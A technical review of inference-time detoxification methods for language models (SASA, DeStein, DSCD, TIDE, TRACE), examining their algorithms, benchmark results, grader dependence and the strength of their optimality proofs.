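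Ko and colleagues suggest that safety training makes a model's hidden states more informative about toxicity. This is plausible, but Llama 3.1 is also newer and was trained on different data. Testing the version of Llama 3.1-8B without instruction tuning would separate the two explanations. Either way, the result is encouraging because most people now use instruction-tuned models.

#### Adding a word filter

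The researchers also combined SASA with a ban on 403 words. For Llama 2 on the challenging prompts at β = 500, this lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.426 to 0.178 and the toxic rate from 44.7% to 8.0%. Perplexity rose from 7.20 to 19.66.

Most of that increase comes from the filter. Even with SASA at its mildest, β = 10, adding the filter raised perplexity from 5.72 to 14.15 and brought average maximum toxicity to 0.517. SASA alone nearly matched that toxicity at β = 100 (0.528) with half the perplexity. Stronger steering is therefore a better choice than banning words for moderate detoxification.

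The filter's large effect shows what kind of toxicity SASA leaves behind. Several of the published failures contain a single swearword that the prompt had made almost inevitable. In one, the prompt is a complaint about automated phone messages that breaks off at "don't give a". Nucleus sampling may then remove every civil candidate, and SASA cannot promote a removed word at any value of β.

### Dependence on the base model

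SASA can only use distinctions that the base model's hidden states already contain. Ko and colleagues call this its main limitation and expect it to matter most for small models. Their GPT-2 Large results fit that expectation. On non-toxic prompts at a perplexity of about 10, RAD's average maximum toxicity was 0.114 and SASA's was 0.191. On challenging prompts, RAD reached 0.383 at a perplexity of 10.26, while SASA was still at 0.433 at a higher perplexity of 13.64.

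SASA's better results on Llama 2 may be due partly to the vocabulary mismatch that Deng and Raffel blamed for RAD's weaker results on Llama models, and not only to the size of the base model.

The comparison with Self-Debiasing on GPT-2 Large is also closer than the paper suggests. Ko and colleagues compare an average maximum toxicity of 0.380 for Self-Debiasing with 0.267 for SASA, at perplexities they describe as similar, about 15. The actual perplexities were 14.27 and 15.40, and SASA's toxicity falls steeply in that range. Linear interpolation between SASA's results at perplexities of 13.64 and 15.19 gives a toxicity of about 0.38 at 14.27, the same as Self-Debiasing. SASA is clearly ahead with stronger steering, because Self-Debiasing reached 0.263 only at a perplexity of 23.55.

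SASA also depends on the sampling temperature, and Saglam and Kalogerias found it ineffective at 0.1.

### DeStein: shifting the hidden vectors

SASA measures where a text lies relative to toxic language but leaves the hidden states as they are. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *DESTEIN*, instead push the hidden vectors in a civil direction. Their method, DeStein, finds this direction once, before any text generation, from pairs of toxic and civil texts:

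1. GPT-2 Large writes 10,000 texts without a prompt, and Perspective picks out the 500 most toxic.
2. GPT-4 rephrases each one politely while keeping its meaning.
3. The researchers keep pairs whose two texts are about equally likely under the model, so that the difference between them reflects toxicity more than fluency. They also add a short hand-written prompt to each text.
4. They run 20 of these pairs through the base model. For each attention head, they average the difference between the civil and toxic vectors to get a direction d.

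During generation, the program replaces each head's vector h with

h + α · a · d

where α sets the overall strength and a is the accuracy of a simple classifier that tries to tell toxic from civil texts using that head alone. Heads that separate the two kinds of text well therefore receive a larger shift.

This resembles Toxification Reversal, but DeStein's fixed direction avoids the extra runs for every token. Its averaging is also simpler than SASA's fit, because it has no equivalent of Σ⁻¹ to discount noisy components. Twenty pairs are enough for a usable average, and 60 gave no better results, though 20 would be far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for SASA.

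| DeStein | Toxic rate, toxic prompts | Toxic rate, non-toxic prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | 83.9% → 11.1% | 29.6% → 1.2% |
| Llama 2-7B | 83.3% → 30.6% | 26.7% → 3.4% |
| OPT-6.7B | 90.0% → 66.0% | 42.2% → 10.4% |

DeStein worked very well on GPT-2 Large, where DExperts had a toxic rate of 15.8% on the same toxic prompts and twice DeStein's perplexity. DeStein did less well on OPT, which shows that a method tuned on one model may not transfer fully to another.

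The classifiers that weight the heads contributed almost nothing. In a test on 100 prompts, giving every head the same weight raised average maximum toxicity only from 0.203 to 0.207 and left perplexity almost unchanged. The source of the toxic texts mattered far more. When the pairs came from an existing dataset instead of text the model generated itself, average maximum toxicity was 0.327, though perplexity was lower. Wang and colleagues also found that a model's own text worked best for retraining.

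DeStein applies the same shift whether or not the text is toxic. On GPT-2 Large, perplexity rose by 39% on both toxic and non-toxic prompts. Li and colleagues suggest adding a toxicity classifier to decide when to steer. The shift also lowered Llama 2-13B's MMLU accuracy from 55.7% to 53.0%, the same drop as with a lightweight form of DAPT.

The DeStein paper describes its method as free of auxiliary models, but Saglam and Kalogerias mark it as using a learned module. Their classification is fair, since DeStein gets its directions from labelled examples and its weights from trained classifiers.

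### DSCD: contrasting the model's own layers

A third way to use the hidden states needs no fitted direction. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, compare the predictions that different layers of the model would make. The model normally computes logits only from its last layer, but the program can apply the same calculation to any earlier layer. DSCD uses four of these distributions:

- The output layer gives the model's ordinary predictions, q_E.
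- The "toxic layer", q_T, is the one where the hidden states for a safe and an unsafe response differ most.
- The "safety layer", q_S, is the one whose predictions differ most from the toxic layer's.
- The "hallucination layer", q_H, is the one whose predictions differ most from the output layer's.

The program combines the last three into q_B = q_H − q_S + q_T and samples each token with a probability proportional to q_E / q_B. It samples only from tokens at least a tenth as likely as the output layer's most likely token.

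Suppose an insult has q_E = 0.5, q_T = 0.5, q_S = 0.1 and q_H = 0.1, and a civil word has q_E = 0.2, q_T = 0.05, q_S = 0.05 and q_H = 0.1. Then q_B is 0.5 for the insult and 0.1 for the civil word, so the ratios q_E/q_B are 1 and 2. If these are the only candidates, the civil word now has a probability of two-thirds. The formula breaks down if q_S is larger than q_T + q_H, because q_B is then negative and the method can't take its logarithm.

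The procedure does not fully justify the names "safety layer" and "toxic layer". The safety layer is only the one least like the toxic layer, and in Llama 2 it was usually an early layer, where predictions are still poor. The toxic layer was usually near the end of the network. Since each layer adds to the hidden states, differences between any two texts may tend to grow with depth, regardless of toxicity.

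Dong and colleagues tested DSCD on SafeEdit, a set of adversarial requests for harmful content, so the results aren't comparable with SASA's. The figures are average shares of safe responses, according to two different judges:

| | Judged by a RoBERTa classifier | Judged by GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2-7B-chat | 57.5% → 65.9% | 42.9% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2-7B-instruct | 42.1% → 57.9% | 36.7% → 41.6% |

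The improvement is about a third as large when GPT-4o is the judge. Dong and colleagues explain that the RoBERTa classifier mainly detects particular words and doesn't capture the meaning of the response. Much of DSCD's apparent benefit may therefore come from avoiding those words without removing the harmful content.

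## TIDE: adjusting the prompt's embeddings by trial and scoring

SASA and DeStein need labelled texts to find the direction in a model's hidden states that corresponds to more civil text. TIDE ("test-time iterative detoxification via embeddings"), by Saglam and Kalogerias, instead searches for a direction separately for each prompt. It shifts the numbers in the prompt's input embeddings, has the model write a continuation, and scores it with a toxicity classifier. After several trials, it uses the scores to estimate which way to move the embeddings. Saglam and Kalogerias compare this to tuning a radio by ear without opening it.

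TIDE doesn't change the model's weights, its logits or the wording of the prompt. In the researchers' own table, it is the only method that has an optimality guarantee and needs no retraining, gradient access, auxiliary modules or prompt templates. It does rely on a ready-made classifier. The experiments used Perspective, with about 29 calls per prompt on GPT-2 Large. Jigsaw is closing Perspective and offers no help with moving to a replacement, but TIDE can use any scorer that returns a continuous number.

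### Estimating a gradient from scores alone

Let X be the prompt's embeddings, a table with one row per token. The model turns X into a text f(X), and the classifier gives that text a toxicity score h. TIDE tries to minimise

Φ(X) = h(f(X))

PPLM would find the way down by backpropagation. That is impossible here, because the text consists of separately drawn tokens and Perspective runs on Google's servers, where users see only the final score. TIDE instead uses zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates a gradient from the values of a function. It starts from a smoothed version of the objective:

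Φ_μ(X) = E[ Φ(X + μU) ]

U is a table of random numbers of the same shape as X, drawn from the standard normal distribution, and μ sets the size of the noise. The score itself can jump when a tiny shift changes one word of the continuation, but its average over many random shifts changes gradually. Saglam and Kalogerias take the gradient of this average from a 2017 result by Nesterov and Spokoiny:

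∇Φ_μ(X) = E[ (Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)) / μ · U ]

An example with a single number shows why scores are enough. Suppose the prompt is x = 2 and its toxicity is Φ(x) = 0.2x². The current score is 0.8 and the true slope is also 0.8, but the program doesn't know the formula and can only request scores. With μ = 0.1, four random draws give:

| Random draw u | Score at 2 + 0.1u | Change in score, divided by μ | Multiplied by u |
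| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.841 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| −1.2 | 0.707 | −0.93 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.874 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| −1.0 | 0.722 | −0.78 | 0.78 |

The last column averages 0.69, fairly close to 0.8. Moving up raised the score and moving down lowered it, so every product is positive and the program should move down. For small μ, the change divided by μ is roughly the slope times u, so each product is roughly the slope times u². Since u² averages 1, the mean approaches the true slope as the number of draws grows.

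Subtracting the current score makes the estimate much steadier and doesn't change its long-run average. Without the subtraction, the first two products would be 4.2 and −8.5.

The embeddings of a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 Large contain 12,800 numbers. Each trial changes all of them at once but returns only one score, so the estimate attributes the change in score to every number, including those that had no effect on it. These errors cancel only over many trials. If the score depended linearly on the embeddings, eight trials would give a direction whose cosine similarity with the true gradient is about √(8/12,800), or 0.025, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Almost all of each step would therefore go in directions unrelated to toxicity. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that statistical theory requires many more trials, but suggest that detoxification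 needs only a rough direction.

### The algorithm

For each prompt, TIDE works as follows:

1. The model continues the prompt from its current embeddings X, and Perspective scores the continuation.
2. The program makes N copies of X and adds different random noise μUᵢ to each. The model continues every copy, and Perspective scores the results.
3. From these N + 1 scores, the program computes the estimate g = (1/N) Σᵢ (Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ · Uᵢ.
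4. It moves the embeddings a fixed distance η in the opposite direction: X ← X − η g/‖g‖.
5. If the cosine similarity between the new and the original embeddings is below a limit κ, it moves them back to that limit.
6. The model continues the new embeddings. If the score is below 0.5, the program stops. Otherwise it repeats the procedure, for up to about ten iterations.

Step 4 must divide by ‖g‖ because the size of the estimate varies greatly between prompts, and a large estimate could push the embeddings far outside the range the model was trained on. The cosine limit serves the same purpose but is loose, since its value of 0.2 allows an angle of up to 78 degrees between the original and adjusted embeddings.

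| | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers per embedding | 1,280 | 4,096 |
| Trials per iteration, N | 8 | 16 |
| Noise scale, μ | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Step length, η | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Lowest cosine similarity, κ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average iterations, challenging prompts | 3.17 | 3.15 |
| Continuations scored per prompt | about 29 | about 54 |

The trials move the embeddings much further from the original prompt than the steps do. For a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 Large, the noise added in a trial has a total length of about 11 (0.1 × √12,800), while a step has a length of 1.5. In Llama, the lengths are about 6 and 0.3.

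Saglam and Kalogerias chose TIDE's settings for GPT-2 by trying 126 combinations on about 100 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts whose continuations were extremely toxic. For each of the other models, they rescaled the candidate values to the size of that model's embeddings and searched again. The tuning prompts probably overlap with the challenging prompts in the main test, which would give TIDE a small advantage.

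Because the program checks the score only after a step, it adjusts every prompt at least once, even a harmless one. On BOLD, the collection of Wikipedia openings, it averaged 1.00 iterations for Llama and 1.02 for GPT-2 Large, although these models rarely wrote anything toxic there. A later version, in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026), checks the score first and leaves the prompt unchanged if the score is already low.

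### The adjusted prompt still decodes to the same words

Embeddings can be turned back into text by replacing each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. When the researchers did this after optimisation, they recovered the original prompt exactly, for every prompt and every trial. The model receives vectors that don't exactly match any token's embedding, and these lead to different hidden states and a different continuation. TIDE therefore detoxifies text without replacing rude words in the prompt with polite ones.

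*Test-Time Safety Alignment* offers a geometric explanation. A vocabulary has only about 100,000 tokens in a space of more than 1,000 dimensions, so the region of vectors closest to any one token is large compared with the steps.

This finding is weaker evidence that the shifts are small. In so many dimensions, a random shift is nearly perpendicular to the line between any two tokens. If one of GPT-2 Large's embeddings moves a distance of 3 in a random direction, it typically moves only about 0.08 toward or away from any particular other token. An embedding can therefore move far and still be closest to its original token.

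### What happens when the settings change

Saglam and Kalogerias varied the settings one at a time on GPT-2 Large and Qwen3-4B. Raising κ kept the embeddings closer to the original and made the continuations more fluent but also more toxic. This suggests that the shifts that reduce toxicity rotate the embeddings noticeably, even though they still decode to the same words.

The other two tests are more puzzling. Toxicity didn't fall steadily as the researchers increased the noise scale from a tenth to five times the chosen μ, or the number of trials per iteration from 1 to 128. Their explanation is that changing μ changes the smoothed objective, and that a more accurate gradient may still lead to a worse local minimum. That is possible, but under the linear approximation above, going from 8 to 128 trials makes the estimated direction about four times as accurate, which should usually help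 a method that follows the gradient. A simpler explanation also fits the result: almost any disturbance of the embeddings changes the continuation, and the program keeps disturbing them until a continuation passes.

#### Averaging at temperature 1.0

The main experiments use a temperature of 0.1, at which the model nearly always gives the same continuation for the same embeddings. At higher temperatures, two continuations of identical embeddings can have very different scores, and dividing by μ = 0.1 makes that difference ten times larger. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 0.42, which becomes 4.2 after the division. Random variation this large can easily hide the effect of the shift.

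At temperature 1.0, the researchers therefore replaced each score with the average of eight continuations, which would reduce the noise in this example from 4.2 to 1.5. One iteration with eight trials then takes 72 continuations instead of nine. On the challenging prompts, with 25 graded continuations each, the results were:

| Temperature 1.0 | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity | Average iterations |
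| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.912 → 0.324 | 99.1% → 0.0% | 7.66 → 13.98 | 2.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.589 → 0.233 | 63.7% → 0.0% | 7.59 → 7.87 | 1.35 |

TIDE needed fewer iterations than at temperature 0.1, where it averaged 3.17 and 1.63. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute this to the less noisy estimate and suggest that averaging fewer than eight continuations may be enough.

The toxic rates of zero are surprising because the stopping rule only requires the average score of eight continuations to be below 0.5, so individual ones can score higher. Apparently, none of the roughly 30,000 graded continuations from either model scored above 0.5. TIDE may have made toxic text that rare, but the same pattern would appear if each graded continuation had itself been required to pass the 0.5 test. The published algorithm returns adjusted embeddings, not a finished text, so it doesn't show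 which of these happened.

### Optimising against the grader

TIDE keeps adjusting a prompt's embeddings until Perspective gives a score below 0.5. The toxic rate counts Perspective scores above 0.5, so a very low rate is partly built in. On GPT-2 Large at temperature 0.1, TIDE's toxic rate on the challenging prompts was 0.3%, while RAD's was 6.6% at β = 75. Their average maximum toxicity was almost the same, at 0.156 and 0.159. The large gap in toxic rates therefore reflects where the scores fall relative to the threshold more than how toxic the texts are overall.

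Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that TIDE, unlike its rivals, consults the grader while it works. In reply, they rescored the same continuations with the open classifier Detoxify and compared TIDE with the version of RAD whose perplexity was closest. The table gives average maximum toxicity under both classifiers:

| | TIDE, Perspective | RAD, Perspective | TIDE, Detoxify | RAD, Detoxify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
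| GPT-2 Large | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.114 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.184 | 0.194 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.151 | 0.206 | 0.112 | 0.145 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.144 | 0.275 | 0.091 | 0.237 |

TIDE still leads on all four models under Detoxify, so its advantage doesn't come only from quirks in Perspective's scoring. But on GPT-2 Large its lead over RAD shrinks from 25% to 6%, which suggests that most of that lead was specific to Perspective. The lead on Llama was already small under Perspective. The better evidence for TIDE comes from Gemma and Qwen, where it leads by 23% and 62% under Detoxify.

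The check leaves out Detoxify's toxic rates, the measure that the stopping rule affects most. Detoxify is also not a fully independent measure. Its developers trained it on comments from Jigsaw's competitions, so it may share some of Perspective's errors. Human ratings would be more informative. Welbl and colleagues found that after strong detoxification, people more often disagreed with the classifier about texts it still scored as toxic. Human readers may therefore see a smaller difference than toxic rates of 0.3% and 6.6% suggest. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias describe the goal of their earlier work as reducing "surface-level profanity".

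### Would resampling do as well?

With GPT-2 Large, TIDE generates about 29 continuations per prompt and scores them all with Perspective. Best-of-n sampling would be a simpler way to use the same number of continuations. It would draw 29 from the unmodified model and keep the least toxic one. A variant uses fewer continuations by stopping at the first one that scores below 0.5, as TIDE does.

The TIDE paper includes neither as a baseline. Its baselines are RAD and SASA and, for GPT-2 Large only, DExperts, GeDi, DeStein and Toxification Reversal. None of them uses Perspective during generation, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of following an estimated gradient from that of trying repeatedly with the grader's help. The benefit of repeated tries could be large. If the draws are independent, the chance that all 29 are toxic is only 0.15% for a prompt that leads to toxic text 80%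 of the time, and 4.7% for one that does so 90% of the time.

Temperature complicates the comparison between TIDE and plain resampling. At 0.1, repeated draws are nearly identical, so resampling would often return the same toxic text. At 1.0 they vary, but unmodified GPT-2 Large then has a perplexity of 7.66, compared with TIDE's 5.53 at temperature 0.1. TIDE may therefore have the advantage of varying the output without a higher temperature. A fair baseline would resample at several temperatures between 0.1 and 1.0.

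Resampling looks more attractive if the application needs a temperature of 1.0 anyway. At that temperature, TIDE uses about 160 continuations per prompt on GPT-2 Large and nearly doubles the perplexity, from 7.66 to 13.98. The best of many unmodified continuations would probably stay closer to 7.66.

Another baseline would keep TIDE's noise but drop its gradient estimate. In each iteration, the model generates continuations from N noisy copies of the prompt, and TIDE uses their scores but discards the texts. The baseline would instead return the least toxic of these texts. If it worked as well as TIDE, the gradient estimate would be unnecessary.

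#### Evidence that the steps help

The BOLD results suggest that a single step lowers the toxicity score slightly even without selection. Unmodified Qwen3-4B had a toxic rate of 0.0% on these prompts, so the program almost always stopped after one step and the stopping rule rejected almost nothing. Its average maximum toxicity still fell from 0.031 to 0.025. For GPT-2 Large, which had a toxic rate of 1.4% without TIDE, it fell from 0.059 to 0.038. However, random noise might have the same effect, and readers would hardly notice a difference between scores this low.

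*Test-Time Safety Alignment* comes closer to testing noise alone. It applies nearly the same algorithm to models tuned to follow instructions, with OpenAI's moderation service as the scorer and a stricter stopping threshold of 0.1. The service flagged instruction-tuned Llama 3.1-8B's responses to 218 of 2,000 adversarial prompts. The optimisation reduced this number to zero, usually after one step. RESTA, which adds random noise to ten copies of the embeddings and takes a majority vote on how the response begins, reduced it only to 199.

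This suggests that random noise alone is not enough. But RESTA doesn't use the moderation scores to choose among its copies, so again only one of the two methods has access to the grader. Llama's results also barely depended on the number of trials, and Saglam and Kalogerias report that even a single trial can give enough signal, so it is again unclear how much the accuracy of the gradient contributes.

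#### Evidence on resampling

The best evidence for resampling comes from Welbl and colleagues' four-sample filter, which did far better than PPLM. They filtered with a separate BERT classifier to avoid using Perspective both to choose the texts and to grade them. Training the model on only the 22% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores and then applying the filter reduced the toxic rate on toxic prompts to 8%, compared with 31% for the filter alone. A resampling baseline matched to TIDE would have about seven times as many draws and could use the grader itself to choose among them.

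The detoxification experiments in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025), for example, include such a baseline, which draws ten continuations and keeps the one that a toxicity classifier scores lowest.

Best-of-n sampling helped much less in *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), which started from a version of GPT-2 Large that PPO had already made less toxic. Picking the best of 20 continuations lowered average maximum toxicity only from 0.188 to 0.178. A tree search, which explores several possible next tokens and looks a few steps ahead, lowered it to 0.124. However, most of this model's continuations were probably clean already, which left less to gain from choosing among them. The experiment also chose continuations using the value model from PPO training, which predicts the eventual reward, rather than Perspective. The result shows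 that resampling doesn't always help much, but it is weak evidence about unmodified GPT-2 with the grader making the choice.

A larger n also gives resampling more chances to find texts that the scorer misjudges. In an experiment on mathematics problems, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) found that accuracy first rose with n and then fell. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose a variant that provably avoids this problem when success is measured by how often one answer beats another. TIDE faces the same risk, since it also searches for text with a low score. A fair test would give both methods the same classifier and the same number of continuations, and have people judge the results.

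## What the optimality guarantees prove

The two comparison tables credit four methods with an optimality guarantee. Ko and colleagues credit PPO, Rectification and SASA. Saglam and Kalogerias leave PPO out of their table and credit Rectification, SASA and TIDE. The same mark covers four quite different results:

| | What the method optimises | What it chooses | What the result assumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
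| PPO | Expected reward minus a KL penalty | Probabilities of whole continuations | Training reaches the known solution |
| Rectification | Nothing (it caps risky tokens) | Probabilities of the next token | The learned risks meet three conditions, and sampling respects the caps |
| SASA | Expected normalised margin minus a KL penalty | Probabilities of the next token | Only that each token has a fixed score |
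| TIDE | The continuation's toxicity score | The prompt's embeddings | The score changes smoothly with the embeddings |

PPO and SASA have the same kind of objective, but PPO approximates the solution for whole texts through training, while SASA computes it exactly for one token at a time. Rectification's theorems establish a safety condition that many ways of generating text satisfy, including ones that produce harmless gibberish. TIDE's claim is about the direction of a single step.

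### SASA's proof also covers RAD

SASA's proof holds for scores from any source, including RAD's rewards. RAD's probabilities, softmax(z + βρ), therefore maximise

Σᵢ pᵢ ρᵢ − (1/β) KL(p‖q)

over all distributions on RAD's k candidates, where q is the base model's distribution over those candidates. In the earlier "My neighbour is a" example with β = 10, RAD's probabilities score 0.81 on this objective. The unmodified model scores 0.70, and always choosing "teacher" scores 0.76.

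Neither table, however, lists an optimality guarantee for RAD. The SASA paper includes a proof and the RAD paper doesn't, but the methods themselves don't differ in this respect.

RAD's version is arguably more natural because it maximises the reward itself. SASA's stated aim is a high margin, but its proof uses the softmax of the margins, which can rank improvements differently. Suppose three tokens have margins of 3, 1 and −5, with only the last on the toxic side. Their normalised margins are 0.881, 0.119 and 0.0003. Moving probability from the toxic token to the mildly civil one raises the expected normalised margin by 0.119 per unit of probability. Moving it from the mildly civil token to the very civil one raises it by 0.762, although the difference in margin is only a third as large.

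The proof extends well beyond RAD. DExperts is optimal in the same sense if the score is log(p⁺/p⁻), the logarithm of the ratio between the expert's and the anti-expert's probabilities, and GeDi is optimal if the score is the logarithm of the probability that the text is civil. In fact, any distribution p′ that gives every candidate a positive probability is the optimum for some score, namely

r(v) = (1/β) log( p′(v) / q(v) )

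Optimality here is relative to the score, so a program that doubled the probability of every insult would be optimal for a score that rewards insults. The proof is still useful because it shows what β does and why adding scores to logits is a sensible way to steer a model. But it gives no reason to expect SASA to detoxify better than RAD, DExperts or GeDi, because that depends on how well each score measures toxicity.

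### One good token or one good text

Suppose two possible first tokens, A and B, are equally likely and look equally safe. If the base model writes the rest, the text turns toxic 80% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. A rule that scores only the text so far gives both tokens the same score. Its exact optimum is to leave them at 50% each, because any change would increase the KL penalty without improving the score, so the chance of a toxic ending stays at 45%.

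Now take the whole-text objective, with a reward of −1 for a toxic text, 0 for a civil one and β = 3. The best solution multiplies the probability of every toxic text by exp(−3), or about 0.05, and then rescales. Toxic texts start with a total probability of 0.45 and civil texts with 0.55, so the new chance of a toxic text is

0.45 × 0.05 / (0.45 × 0.05 + 0.55) ≈ 0.04

Part of this reduction comes from steering later tokens, which SASA and RAD also do. To separate the two effects, suppose that the second token completes the text and makes its toxicity obvious:

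| | Probability of A | Chance of a toxic ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified model | 50% | 45% |
| One-token rule, first token only | 50% | 45% |
| One-token rule, both tokens | 50% | 8.6% |
| Whole-text optimum, first token only | 21% | 25% |
| Whole-text optimum, both tokens | 21% | 3.9% |

The one-token rule recovers most of the loss at the second token, but its final toxicity is still more than twice that of the whole-text optimum. It would do worse if nucleus sampling left only insults after A.

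A method that works token by token can reach the whole-text optimum if it uses the right score. That score is

s(v) = (1/β) log E[ exp(β r) | text + v ]

where E averages over everything the base model might write after token v. In the example, s is −0.48 for A and −0.03 for B, and the one-token formula then gives A its optimal 21%. The formula is therefore not what separates SASA from whole-text optimality. The hard part is computing s, which requires a sum over all possible continuations.

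RAD's training target is closer to the average outcome, which here is −0.8 for A and −0.1 for B. With these scores, A's probability falls to 11%. If the second step stays the same, the chance of a toxic ending is 2.3%, lower than at the optimum. The average outcome overstates the danger of A because it ignores later steering, so the result moves further from the base model than the objective justifies. "Optimal" refers to the balance between reducing toxicity and staying close to the base model, so a method can be less toxic than the optimum and still not be optimal.

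Rectification also accounts for later tokens. Given the base model's exact risks, it would cap the probability of A at 0.2 and B at 0.9. Moving A's excess probability to B would lower the chance of a toxic ending to 24%, even if the base model generated the second token without intervention. But the theorem doesn't specify the best distribution within the caps. The caps also rule out always choosing B, the safest option, because B's probability can't exceed 0.9.

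### TIDE's objective has cliffs

TIDE tries to minimise Φ(X), the toxicity score of the continuation that the model writes from prompt embeddings X. The theory behind its gradient estimate uses two assumptions. The first is that Φ is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that moving the embeddings a distance D changes the score by at most L × D for some constant L. The other is that Φ's gradient also changes gradually. If both hold, the gradient of the smoothed objective differs from the true one by at most

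C μ L (Td)^(3/2)

where μ is the size of the random noise, T the number of prompt tokens, d the length of each embedding and C a constant.

Both assumptions fail under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the token with the highest logit. Most tiny shifts of the embeddings leave the same token on top at every position, so the text and its score don't change. When the logits of the top two tokens cross, one word changes, the rest of the sentence may change with it, and the score jumps. The objective is therefore flat between jumps, and its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Saglam and Kalogerias used TIDE in nearly these conditions. They tuned its settings at temperature 0, where decoding is greedy, and ran the main experiments at 0.1.

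Smoothing can still produce a useful direction near a jump in the score. Suppose a prompt is a single number x, and its score is 0.2 up to x = 1 and 0.8 beyond it. At x = 1.05, the slope of the score is zero. With μ = 0.1, some of the random trials land below 1 and get the lower score, so the smoothed objective has a slope of about 2.1, which correctly indicates that x should decrease. With μ = 0.01, the jump is five standard deviations away and the smoothed slope is below 0.0001. At x = 1.5 with μ = 0.1, the jump is again five standard deviations away, and the smoothed slope is also below 0.0001.

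The formula for the smoothed gradient therefore still holds when the objective has jumps, because it requires only that scores stay within a fixed range. However, the smoothed gradient loses its connection to the original objective. In the paper, the estimate is meant to recover the true gradient direction as the noise shrinks and the number of trials grows, but where the objective is flat, the true gradient is zero and has no direction.

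Random sampling removes sudden jumps from the expected score, since the probability of each continuation changes smoothly with the embeddings. Saglam and Kalogerias make this argument for their experiments at temperature 1.0, where they average several continuations. At temperature 0.1 the expected score is also smooth, but much steeper. With two candidate tokens, moving one token's logit from 0.2 below the other's to 0.2 above it raises that token's probability from 0.45 to 0.55 at temperature 1.0, and from 0.12 to 0.88 at temperature 0.1.

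Even where both assumptions hold, the bound is very loose. For a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 Large, Td is 12,800 and μ is 0.1, so the bound allows the gradient estimate to be off by about 145,000 × C × L. Unless L is very small, an estimate within the bound could point in any direction.

Saglam and Kalogerias concede that their assumptions are "not directly verifiable" by querying the model and say that the assumptions serve only to motivate the method. They still call TIDE "near-optimal" and suggest that it largely solves detoxification through embeddings, but the theory shows at best that each small step goes roughly in the direction of steepest descent. It doesn't show that the steps lead to the lowest toxicity available, and the program doesn't look for that minimum, since it stops once the score is below 0.5.

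The paper also describes TIDE's trade-off between toxicity and fluency as close to the best possible. No theorem about TIDE's objective could prove this, because the objective doesn't include fluency. TIDE has the weakest claim of the four to a mark for optimality, although this doesn't count against its experimental results.

### Exact lookahead in a simpler model

Computing the whole-text score s exactly is infeasible for a large language model. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, compute it exactly for a much simpler model that imitates the large one. Their method, TRACE, samples each token from

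p(v | text) × P(civil | text + v)

after rescaling. The language model supplies the first factor. The second is the chance that the finished text will be civil, averaged over every possible continuation. If both factors were exact, this would be the whole-text optimum for β = 1, with the logarithm of the probability that a text is civil as its reward.

The simpler model is a hidden Markov model. At each position it is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, and that state determines the probabilities of the current token and the next state. TRACE combines it with a simple classifier, which gives every token x a weight w(x) between 0 and 1 and estimates the chance that a text is civil as the product of its tokens' weights.

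These two choices make the sum over continuations manageable. Suppose there are only two states, "calm" and "angry", and that words have an average weight of 0.99 in the calm state and 0.70 in the angry one. Calm leads to calm 90% of the time, and angry leads to angry 80% of the time. The program works backwards from the end:

1. With one word left, the expected weight from the calm state is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.961. From the angry state it is 0.758.
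2. With two words left, it reuses these results. From the calm state the expected product is 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.961 + 0.1 × 0.70 × 0.758 = 0.909. From the angry state it is 0.615.
3. It then scores the candidates for the current token. If "yelled" leaves the model in the angry state with probability 0.9, its factor is 0.9 × 0.615 + 0.1 × 0.909 = 0.644. If "waved" does so with probability 0.1, its factor is 0.880.

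This calculation covers all 2.5 billion two-token endings from a 50,000-token vocabulary in a few multiplications. It makes "yelled" less likely than "waved", although neither word is rude. The backward results don't depend on the prompt, so the program can compute them once and reuse them.

Weng and colleagues fitted the hidden Markov model, with 4,096 hidden states, to ten million texts generated by GPT-2 Large. TRACE lowered GPT-2 Large's toxic rate on non-toxic prompts from 25.4% to 2.6%, and perplexity rose from 25.57 to 27.51. An extra transformation that exaggerates the differences between estimates lowered the toxic rate to 1.6%, with a perplexity of 29.83. Generation took about 10% longer.

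#### Where the approximation goes

TRACE computes its sum exactly but from approximate components, and the classifier is the cruder one. It multiplies fixed word weights, so "kill" lowers the score by the same factor in a threat as in "kill the lights". Weng and colleagues found that its predictions of toxicity scores had a cross-entropy loss of 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier (lower is better). TRACE's low toxic rate suggests that looking ahead with a poor classifier can still work well, at least on prompts where crude words account for most of the toxicity.

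The hidden Markov model also loses most of the information in the earlier text. Yidou-Weng and colleagues show that its predictions hardly change when "they fired the coach after just one" becomes "they fired the employee after just one", although "season" fits as the next word only for the coach. They also prove that the model's memory is limited, because all information about the earlier text has to pass through the current hidden state. A choice among 4,096 states can carry at most 12 bits.

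The paper's own method, LTLA ("learning to look ahead"), still uses the hidden Markov model to predict the future but uses the language model to represent the past. A small added layer converts the language model's last hidden state into probabilities for the hidden Markov model's 4,096 states, and the exact backward calculation is unchanged. This lowered the perplexity of the hidden Markov model's predictions by roughly 10% to 15% overall and by 60% for the next token.

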